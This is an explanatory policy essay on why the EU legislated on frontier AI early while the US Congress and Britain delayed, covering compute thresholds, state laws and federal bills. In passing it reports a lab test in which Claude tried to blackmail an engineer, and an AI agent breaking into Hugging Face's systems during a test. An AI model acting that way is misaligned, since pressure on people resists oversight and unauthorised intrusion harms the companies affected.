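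Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could react to ChatGPT. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member and one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said the chatbot had revealed a "blind spot" in the EU's policymaking. He had argued before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover such models. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

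Parliament's text applied to the models themselves, regardless of what anyone later built with them. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reported that the text defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A new article, 28b, set out nine obligations for developers. These included identifying and reducing foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, testing the model for qualities such as safety and cybersecurity, and documenting it well enough for other companies to build on it. Makers of generative models such as the one behind ChatGPT would also have to disclose that content came from AI, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in its training data.

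According to *A law for foundation models*, the article came from a first brainstorming at the end of Parliament's negotiations and applied equally to OpenAI and a university spin-off. The analysis recommended limiting the obligations to a few "systemic" models, much as the Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It suggested the amount of computing used in training as one possible test. Negotiators eventually agreed on a very similar approach.

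### France, Germany and Italy

In the autumn of 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, turned against binding rules for foundation models. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called a U-turn. They wanted a code of conduct instead. Developers would publish technical information about each model, including its intended uses and the results of studies of bias, and a European body would write guidelines. There would be no penalties at first, and later only after repeated breaches. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", a phrase that TechInformed quoted from a Reuters report on the paper.

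The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". This had been the Commission's principle in 2021, so they could say that Parliament was the one changing the design of the law. They were also afraid of holding back their own start-ups. President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, according to Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*. A start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI has fewer lawyers, and the same paperwork costs it relatively more.

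The weak point in the argument is that some dangers come from the model itself, so rules for uses alone would have left them to the people least able to fix them. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, every product built on it has that ability, and a company that uses the model for a customer-service tool can do little about it. A company that buys access to a model also cannot correct training data it has never seen.

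Members of Parliament walked out of a meeting with the Council in November after governments asked to exempt foundation models, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*. Spain, which held the Council presidency, wrote a compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk". Companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted. A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules.

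The final talks began on the afternoon of 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for foundation models within the first 22 hours and then moved on to police use of facial recognition and other disputes. They reached agreement late on 8 December, after 37 hours of talks by the count of the commissioner Thierry Breton, who called the deal historic (Breton 2023, *Statement by Commissioner Breton*). Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to foundation models seemed to have prevailed, which is mostly right. The duties were binding, and developers of the most powerful models would have to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and attack the models to find weaknesses. But the heavy duties applied to far fewer developers than in the version Parliament had voted for in June.

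DigitalEurope, a business group, complained that the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned the principle of regulating uses of AI (Cyprus Mail, *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*, 2023). It was correct about the principle, since the 2021 version of the law regulated what people did with AI, while the 2023 version also regulated models based on how powerful they were.

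### The 10^25 threshold

Legislators needed a way to tell which models were powerful enough to warrant the heavier duties, so the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

Developers can estimate the total with a simple rule:

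training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter. It uses about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

- A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. This is about a twelfth of the threshold.
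- A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk.

The second model has fewer than six times as many parameters as the first, but it took about 43 times as much computing to train, because the developer also used far more text.

Spain's compromise had set the threshold for the heavier duties at 10^26, the figure President Biden's executive order had also used in October. Chun and colleagues report that 10^25 was a middle ground between 10^24, which Parliament seems to have wanted, and 10^26, which the Commission seems to have wanted. Both of the models above would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26, and the smaller one would have fallen just below 10^24.

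A developer whose model is above the computing threshold has to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, and can change the threshold as the technology improves. These provisions are necessary because the amount of computing used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. The advantage of using computing is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, without waiting for experts to agree on a test for, say, help with bioweapons.

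### Why the EU started early

People give at least five reasons for the EU's head start, and other countries provide a rough check on each. If a country had the same advantage but wrote no law, the advantage cannot have been enough on its own.

The EU exists in large part to run a single market, and the Commission based the draft AI Act mainly on the EU's power to harmonise national rules that affect trade. Some member states were already considering their own AI laws, which might have left companies facing different requirements in each country. The Commission therefore had a reason to legislate even if nobody in Brussels was alarmed about AI. The US Congress has a comparable power over trade between the states, but it did not pass a general AI law in response to the many AI bills in state legislatures in 2023.

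The EU's draft law had a precedent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The GDPR gave Europeans a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as the refusal of a loan, and it gave European regulators practice in dealing with foreign technology companies. Benizri and colleagues describe how the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban in April, after OpenAI gave users more information and let them opt out of having their data used for training. But the United Kingdom kept its version of the GDPR after it left the EU, and in 2023 its government still preferred to rely on existing regulators.

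The Commission also has the sole right to propose EU laws of this kind. The European Parliament could only ask for a law, though von der Leyen had promised to respond to such requests with legislation. In the US, any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and nearly all of the AI bills introduced in 2023 made no progress. The EU had one draft, with a permanent staff behind it, and Parliament and the Council had to deal with it. The Commission's control over proposals explains a good deal about why the draft survived a change in the technology and two years of argument, but less about why the Commission chose AI in the first place. The British government had a majority and nearly as much control over what its legislature discussed, yet it introduced no AI bill in 2023.

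Few of the leading AI companies were European. *A law for foundation models* doubted that Europe would play much of a role in developing the most capable models, because American and Chinese companies were too far ahead. Europe therefore seemed to have less to lose from strict rules than the United States did. France and Germany began to resist such rules once they had start-ups to protect, which supports this explanation. American companies also lobbied in Brussels, but they were not national champions of any EU country. However, most countries outside Europe also lacked a leading AI company, and most of those had no AI law in progress.

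Finally, EU officials hoped to set standards for the rest of the world. Companies everywhere had adjusted to the GDPR because they wanted European customers, and the Commission wrote of using its regulatory powers "to shape global rules and standards". Its draft covered foreign companies, including some whose systems operated outside the EU but produced results used inside it. Setting global standards is easier for whoever legislates first, which may explain the hurry. Britain also wanted to lead the world on AI, but it hosted a summit instead of legislating.

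Britain is the most useful comparison because it shared three of the EU's five advantages: a data protection law, a government that controlled the legislative agenda, and an ambition to lead. It lacked the other two, since it had no market of 27 countries to hold together and was home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories. The comparison suggests, though it cannot prove, that the single market and the shortage of European AI companies did more than the other three to make the EU different, and neither had much to do with how worried people were.

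### Attention to AI risk, or lucky timing

On one reading, the EU showed foresight. Officials began work in 2018, before most politicians elsewhere were thinking about rules for AI, and they consulted widely. In October 2020 the Council's presidency asked for action on the opacity of AI systems, their bias, their "certain degree of unpredictability" and their partly autonomous behaviour. The last two are close to what people now worry about in frontier models. Tudorache already wanted the law to cover general-purpose models before ChatGPT came out, and the Council had decided to cover them in some form. On this view, ChatGPT only sped up a change already under way.

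The other reading is that the EU was focused on product safety and fundamental rights, and its law came to cover frontier AI because it happened to be unfinished when ChatGPT appeared. The 2021 draft did not mention the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The Council first wanted to exempt such models, then to leave the details for later. If the three institutions had agreed in early 2022, which would have been fast but not impossible, the law would probably have left them out. If ChatGPT had appeared in 2025, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and begin the process again.

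The first reading is clearly right about present harms. Biased hiring software, unfair credit scores and police surveillance are AI risks, and the EU had been working on them for years when most legislatures had not started. The second reading fits the documents better on misuse and loss of control. The Commission designed its list around harms that had already happened or soon would, and nothing in the draft would have required anyone to test a model for help with bioweapons. The EU first addressed those dangers in the systemic-risk rules of late 2023. Spain's compromise defined systemic risk to include threats to national security and public health. *EU reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press report in Arab News, listed cyberattacks and the creation of bioweapons among the dangers that researchers had linked to the most powerful models.

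The EU's ability to act on frontier AI was only partly luck. Its early attention to hiring tools and credit scores had given it a draft law, a team of officials who understood it and a negotiation already in progress. The EU could therefore add a chapter on frontier AI in about a year, even though its officials had mostly not been thinking about the risks of frontier AI before then. Governments that started from nothing in 2023 could not have done that, however worried they were.

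### The law since 2024

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most open-source developers have lighter duties. Developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply.

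The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the annex, including hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028.

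The company with the CV-ranking software therefore has until the end of 2027 to comply with rules the Commission first proposed in April 2021. That proposal did not mention developers of frontier models, but they have had binding duties since 2025.

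## The view that legislators did not understand AI in time

When ChatGPT appeared, EU legislators had a draft law to amend, but the US Congress did not. Perhaps the simplest explanation, which many members of Congress gave themselves, is that they did not understand AI well enough to write one. Few had followed the subject before 2023, they had little technical help, and they spent much of that year learning what officials in Brussels had begun to learn in 2018.

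### Members of Congress on their own ignorance

Less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Goba (2023) quoted several members of the AI Caucus, an informal group of 32 legislators, in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, said people would be surprised how much time he spent telling colleagues that AI's biggest risks did not include "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, blamed "technological illiteracy" for much of Congress's delay in regulating technology. Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, was working on a bill to create a commission that would recommend rules. He said they would go ahead "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about".

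Lieu had already introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, to push Congress to understand AI better, according to Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said, "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area," according to a June 2023 article that Gulf News carried.

Politicians lose little by admitting that a new technology confuses them, and they can use the admission as an excuse. Their behaviour before ChatGPT is better evidence that they did not understand AI in time. Jerry McNerney, who took over the House's AI caucus in 2018, told the same reporters that a typical meeting drew 18 or 20 of the 435 representatives. When Dragoş Tudorache of the European Parliament contacted the caucus in 2020, he found little political momentum. Briefings by Jack Clark of Anthropic drew a few aides before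 ChatGPT and crowds afterwards.

At a June 2023 briefing with MIT professor Antonio Torralba, some senators asked how AI learns and where it gets its data, according to Senator Jacky Rosen, a former programmer who attended. Congress had trouble keeping staff who could have answered such questions, because its pay caps are far below Silicon Valley salaries. That August, 28 congressional staffers attended a three-day workshop at Stanford, as the law firm Akin reported in *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023).

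### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created its own group of experts, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study new technologies for congressional committees. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers.

Representative Mark Takano wanted to bring the office back in 2023. In an article carried by Gulf News, he said Congress lacked expertise that was "in an anticipatory mode" and free of commercial interests. If the office had survived, it might have explained language models to committees in 2019 or 2020, when almost nobody in Congress was asking about them. Without it, members who wanted to learn about AI quickly in 2023 were often taught by the companies they might regulate.

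The loss probably mattered less than this suggests. Congress could still request technology assessments from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, credited that agency's growing resources with better preparation for the hearing with Sam Altman. An advisory office can tell legislators about a problem early, but they still have to want to act on it. The British Parliament has had its own science and technology office since 1989, and Britain passed no general AI law in 2023 either.

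The ignorance explanation is therefore strongest as a claim about timing. A legislature that ignores a technology until the public is alarmed has no proposal ready when action becomes politically possible. Politico's *It's got everyone's attention*, an article from about May 2023, found that "virtually no well-formed proposals exist" in the United States for governing the new systems.

### What Congress proposed in 2023

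The most prominent effort came from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate. In mid-April he announced four "guardrails" for a future law: inform users, give the government more data, reduce potential harm and align AI with "American values". Hardly anyone else in Congress knew the plan was coming, not even the leaders of the committees that would have to write the law. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called the plan "incredibly vague".

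In June Schumer expanded the plan into the SAFE Innovation Framework, which set goals but contained no legal duties. He held nine closed forums for senators between September and December. The first included the heads of the largest technology companies and drew immediate complaints. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who had testified to Congress on AI, wrote that it was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities", according to Fortune (2023). The forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024 that proposed $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left the committees to write any rules.

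Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went much further. They led the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May. Blumenthal had opened that hearing with an imitation of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. He said in July that it had "mesmerized and deeply frightened" many people who heard it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*.

In September the two senators published a framework for a licensing system. A company developing an advanced general-purpose model such as GPT-4 would have had to register with a new independent body. To keep its licence, it would have had to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue over harm, a position they had held for some time, as an explainer that Low (2023) reposted in August shows. The framework would have been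 stricter in one respect than the EU's AI Act, which does not require developers of general-purpose models to have a licence. But the senators did not introduce a bill to create the licensing body that year.

Most of the other proposals were meant to gather more information. Lieu's National AI Commission Act, introduced in June with support from both parties, provided for 20 commissioners, half chosen by each party. The House sent it to the Science Committee, which never voted on it. The biosecurity assessment bill and a companion bill on planning for AI-assisted biological threats did not become law either. Lieu also joined Senator Ed Markey in proposing to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own.

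A Congress that feels ignorant would be expected to order studies, as these bills do, but the explanation does not account well for the licensing framework. Blumenthal and Hawley are lawyers and former state attorneys general, and within four months of Altman's hearing they had an outline that legislative staff could have turned into a bill. Legislators do not need to know how a model works to require that someone qualified test it. Few members of Congress in 1962 are likely to have understood pharmacology, but they still passed the drug law that followed the thalidomide scandal. Anna Lenhart, a former congressional aide on technology, made a similar point in 2023, saying that Congress's job was to understand a technology's effects on society and not its "nuts and bolts".

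### Obstacles that better briefings would not have removed

In 2023 Democrats held the White House and the Senate, and Republicans held the House, so an AI law needed support from both parties. In practice it also needed the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. These requirements alone might have stopped a strict bill, though AI was not yet a very partisan subject, as the pairing of Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, suggests.

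The House could not pass ordinary legislation between 3 October, when it removed its speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and 25 October, when it elected Mike Johnson. The vacancy is a poor explanation for the lack of an AI law, because no major AI bill was waiting for a vote. Committees also kept working, and the House Science Committee scheduled a hearing on managing AI's risks for 18 October. The background paper that House Science Committee Democrats (2023) posted for the hearing still had to explain what "artificial intelligence" meant.

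Split committee powers were a bigger obstacle to AI legislation. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act with overwhelming bipartisan support. It would have required companies to evaluate AI tools they used for "consequential" decisions, which could have included hiring and lending. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, refused to take the bill up, and it died. Politico wrote that she had blocked it "almost single-handedly". In spring 2023, software lobbyists still considered a new version of the bill the best way to pass AI rules, but nobody had reintroduced it.

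That episode suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. A House committee had understood one AI risk well enough to legislate on it a year before Schumer's forums, but a single senator stopped the legislation. Congress had also failed for years to pass laws on data privacy and social media, which most members surely understood better than AI.

Members also disagreed about the danger. Obernolte was trying to get colleagues to stop thinking about killer robots, and the caucus's main worries that February included data privacy and student cheating. Martin Heinrich, who chaired the Senate's AI caucus, was worried that a model could tell someone how to build a bioweapon, and he thought Congress already knew enough to act. He told Politico that Congress could act now or wait until such a case "really bites us in the ass". Lieu argued that a mistaken law would be hard to undo, because "you're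 going to need another act of Congress to correct it".

More knowledge of AI would not necessarily have made legislators regulate it sooner. If ignorance had been the only obstacle, the best-informed members of Congress should have been the most impatient for rules. Heinrich, who trained as an engineer, was impatient, but Lieu, who has a computer science degree, and Obernolte, who was probably the best-qualified member of Congress on AI, both urged caution. Obernolte told ABC News in *Lawmakers research AI to help better legislate tech* (2023) that Congress must not "regulate without understanding what we're doing", and he thought the EU's approach might discourage innovation.

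### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

No comparable survey of members of Congress exists, but there is one of local officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. They drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. About 57 per cent of respondents were Republicans.

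The questions were the same in both years. Officials said what effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050, whether the government should regulate it, and whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about it. They also rated some of 15 specific policies.

| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
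| Same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points in a year, and by 25 points among Republicans. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues could not rule out others. Across the two years, only 30 per cent of the officials felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI and just over half did not, which gives some support to the idea that American politicians were unprepared. Most of the officials also expected that their local government would not have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it.

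But feeling uninformed did not keep a majority of respondents from wanting regulation, and 72 per cent supported rules to make sure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects from AI but differed much more over policy. A briefing on AI is more likely to change what a politician expects the technology to do than how much government the politician wants.

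Local officials do not vote in Congress, and agreeing with a survey question is easier than voting for a bill that a powerful industry opposes. A town councillor can support regulation in general without choosing between licensing and a voluntary code.

### What Congress had learned by 2026

If ignorance was the main obstacle, passing a law should have become easier as members learned, and they have certainly learned. In 2024 the House set up a bipartisan task force of 24 members, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. The task force, which published a long report that December, was close to the commission Lieu had wanted, except that the members did the studying themselves.

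Congressional hearings improved too. At a House hearing in June 2025 on competition with China, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about Anthropic research in which the company's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of a "rogue AI army" and illustrated it with a clip from *The Matrix*. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an account by the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who considered the hearing the most serious discussion Congress had ever held of AI that matches human abilities. Legislators who take loss of control seriously can still conclude that the country must build AI faster. Krishnamoorthi also showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and warned of "extreme risks" if China's Communist Party dominated AI, according to the hearing transcript (U.S.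 Congress, 2025).

In 2025 Congress passed one law on an AI harm, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. It passed with hardly any opposition. Members needed little technical knowledge to understand the harm, and almost nobody defended the people causing it, so the law's passage does not show whether lack of understanding or opposition has held back other AI legislation.

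On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it would have been the first comprehensive federal system for governing AI. Its duties for large developers seemed to draw on existing state laws.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it into 11. In July the Science Committee approved the bills sent to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. "It is a frustratingly slow process," said Obernolte, who by then had as much expertise and seniority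 on the subject as anyone in the House.

In July 2026 an AI agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was roughly the kind of case Heinrich had warned about. Several bills followed. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In 2023 Lieu had wanted a commission before any rules, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that by November 2026 he wanted this bill passed before the new Congress met in January.

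By September, the politicians holding up AI legislation had reasons other than ignorance. That month, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but the House left on schedule. Johnson had already said that AI legislation could not be rushed. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

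### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
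|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revision of a bill from July | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

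The MONITOR Act revives the licensing idea that Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI systems that help to build their successors, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

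That last provision would have sounded eccentric in 2023, and it is good evidence that members and their staff had learned something. Beyer, one of the sponsors, is a fair example. He had gone back to university in his seventies to study machine learning, but ChatGPT still surprised him. He was still asking experts for comments on the text in November 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

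The SAFE AI Act also has a serious weakness, which is that the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Eighteen months before that December, members of Congress were asking about a blackmail attempt in a laboratory test, and by the time of the draft, AI agents had broken into real companies.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Still, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on what a final law should include or whether it should override state rules. Trump could veto whatever they agree on. Some Democrats have suggested a special AI committee to get around the division of powers among committees, but incoming committee leaders were lobbying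 against it to protect their own authority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures are the best test of the ignorance explanation, because most have smaller staffs than Congress and there is little reason to think their members know more about AI. Three state legislatures have still passed laws on frontier AI.

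California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that this is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

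California's experience gives some support to the view that a lack of knowledge held legislators back. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models. The next year he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. Expert advice seems to have made a law easier to agree on, but SB 53 also required much less of companies than SB 1047, which may have mattered more.

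In Utah, the obstacle was White House opposition, not a lack of knowledge. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked for Google, wrote a bill in 2026 covering safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It passed a House committee with no votes against it. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

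### How much of the delay was ignorance

People who think ignorance was the main cause can still answer that a few well-informed members are not a majority. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff doubted that everyone in Congress had spent the previous four years learning about AI as he had. The technology also kept changing, so what members learned in 2023 was partly out of date by 2026.

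Technical details can still undermine a bill. As written, the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the Hugging Face breach, the incident that prompted it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The breach began during one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model the company had not released.

This reply is reasonable for the details of bills, but it does not explain why Congress passed none of them. Legislators often vote on bills they do not understand, following their party leaders, a trusted colleague or a committee. In September 2026, the FRONTIER Act lacked a hearing and a place on the House's schedule, and the people who control those things were not waiting to learn how neural networks work.

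Ignorance explains Congress's late start better than its pace afterward. The EU took just under three years between its expert group, in mid-2018, and a draft law. Congress took a little over three years between Schumer's announcement, in April 2023, and the draft by Obernolte and Trahan. On that comparison, Congress was not much slower at writing a law once it was paying attention, but it began almost five years later. Few members were interested in AI during those years, and most probably did not realize what they were overlooking.

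Even a well-informed Congress might not have passed an AI law in 2023. Schumer modeled his AI plan on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded semiconductor factories and research. He first proposed the idea for that act in 2019, and despite broad support it did not become law until 2022.

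## The view that governments chose to wait

In 2023 many members of the US Congress said they did not yet know enough to regulate AI. Ministers in several other countries instead listed the risks in official documents and argued that legislating so early would be a mistake. If they meant it, they chose not to have binding rules, and that choice may have been sensible.

Put together from several governments' statements, the argument runs like this:

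1. Nobody yet knew which harms from AI would turn out to be serious, so legislators would have been guessing at what to forbid.
2. Laws on data protection, discrimination, product safety and fraud already applied to people who used AI.
3. A law written too early could regulate the wrong thing, and legislatures are slow to correct their mistakes.
4. Strict rules could drive AI companies and investment abroad while doing little for safety.

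### Britain's white paper

British politicians had been making parts of this argument for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it back to 2016, when a House of Commons committee wanted more study before any regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation sufficient and thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". In its 2021 strategy, the government promised a white paper on whether Britain needed AI rules that applied across industries.

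The UK government's white paper came out on 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4, and set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, with no new law or AI regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, would work out what fairness means when a bank uses AI to decide on loans.

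Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that "rushing to legislate too early" could burden businesses unduly. The government also argued that rigid requirements would make it harder to respond to the next advance. It wanted to regulate uses of AI, because the same chatbot can summarise an article or give medical advice, and the risks of these uses are very different.

The plan had a second stage. Officials would monitor how well the principles worked, and "when parliamentary time allows" ministers expected to place a legal duty on regulators to take them into account. They would drop the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. The government also published an impact assessment that compared its approach with doing nothing and with creating a central AI regulator, which suggests that it had not simply overlooked AI. But even the second stage would have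 placed no new duties on AI developers, only on regulators.

The long history shows that ministers did not invent "wait and see" in 2023 to excuse the lack of a law. It is weaker evidence that they chose to wait on frontier AI. Ritchie and colleagues found that officials before ChatGPT focused mostly on bias, transparency and jobs. The 2021 strategy covered catastrophic risks in a section near the end that proposed future work. Britain had decided to wait before regulating hiring software, but it had barely considered whether to wait on the most capable models.

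### Sunak's case against a rush

By October 2023 the British government had considered the risks of AI. A week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak (2023) warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and criminals. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

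Sunak held off on legislating because he wanted a presumption in favour of innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Asked afterwards, he added that encouraging innovation had historically been the right approach for Britain, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. Instead of a law, he offered government expertise. Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety and would set up an institute to test new models.

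In that speech, the prime minister compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and his government paid for a team to study it, which is hard to reconcile with inattention. Studying AI before regulating it also makes sense, since a regulator that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous will enforce a safety law badly.

The weak point in Britain's plan for learning enough to legislate was that it would have stalled if a company had refused access to its models. Sunak said that only the developers were testing the safety of their models and that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But his institute relied on the companies' agreement to show it those models, and it had no legal power to demand one or to stop a release if the tests went badly.

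### How well the reasons hold up

Uncertainty was a much better reason to delay regulating frontier AI than ordinary software. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), called Sunak's claim "overly bleak" because researchers had spent years working out how AI behaves and how to reduce its main social and ethical risks. Bias in hiring tools was already understood in 2023. The dangers of frontier models were more uncertain, and a detailed technical standard for them would probably have been wrong. But a duty to test a model and report the results would have produced the knowledge that ministers said they lacked.

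The claim that existing law already covers AI is mostly true of how AI is used. If an employer's CV-ranking program unfairly rejects women, Britain's Equality Act of 2010 applies just as it would to a prejudiced manager. Even so, the white paper described these laws as a "complex patchwork". The larger gap was in development, since no British regulator was responsible for checking a frontier model before its release. For example, a criminal law against making biological weapons punishes a person who makes one, but doesn't prevent the release of a model that gives good instructions for doing so.

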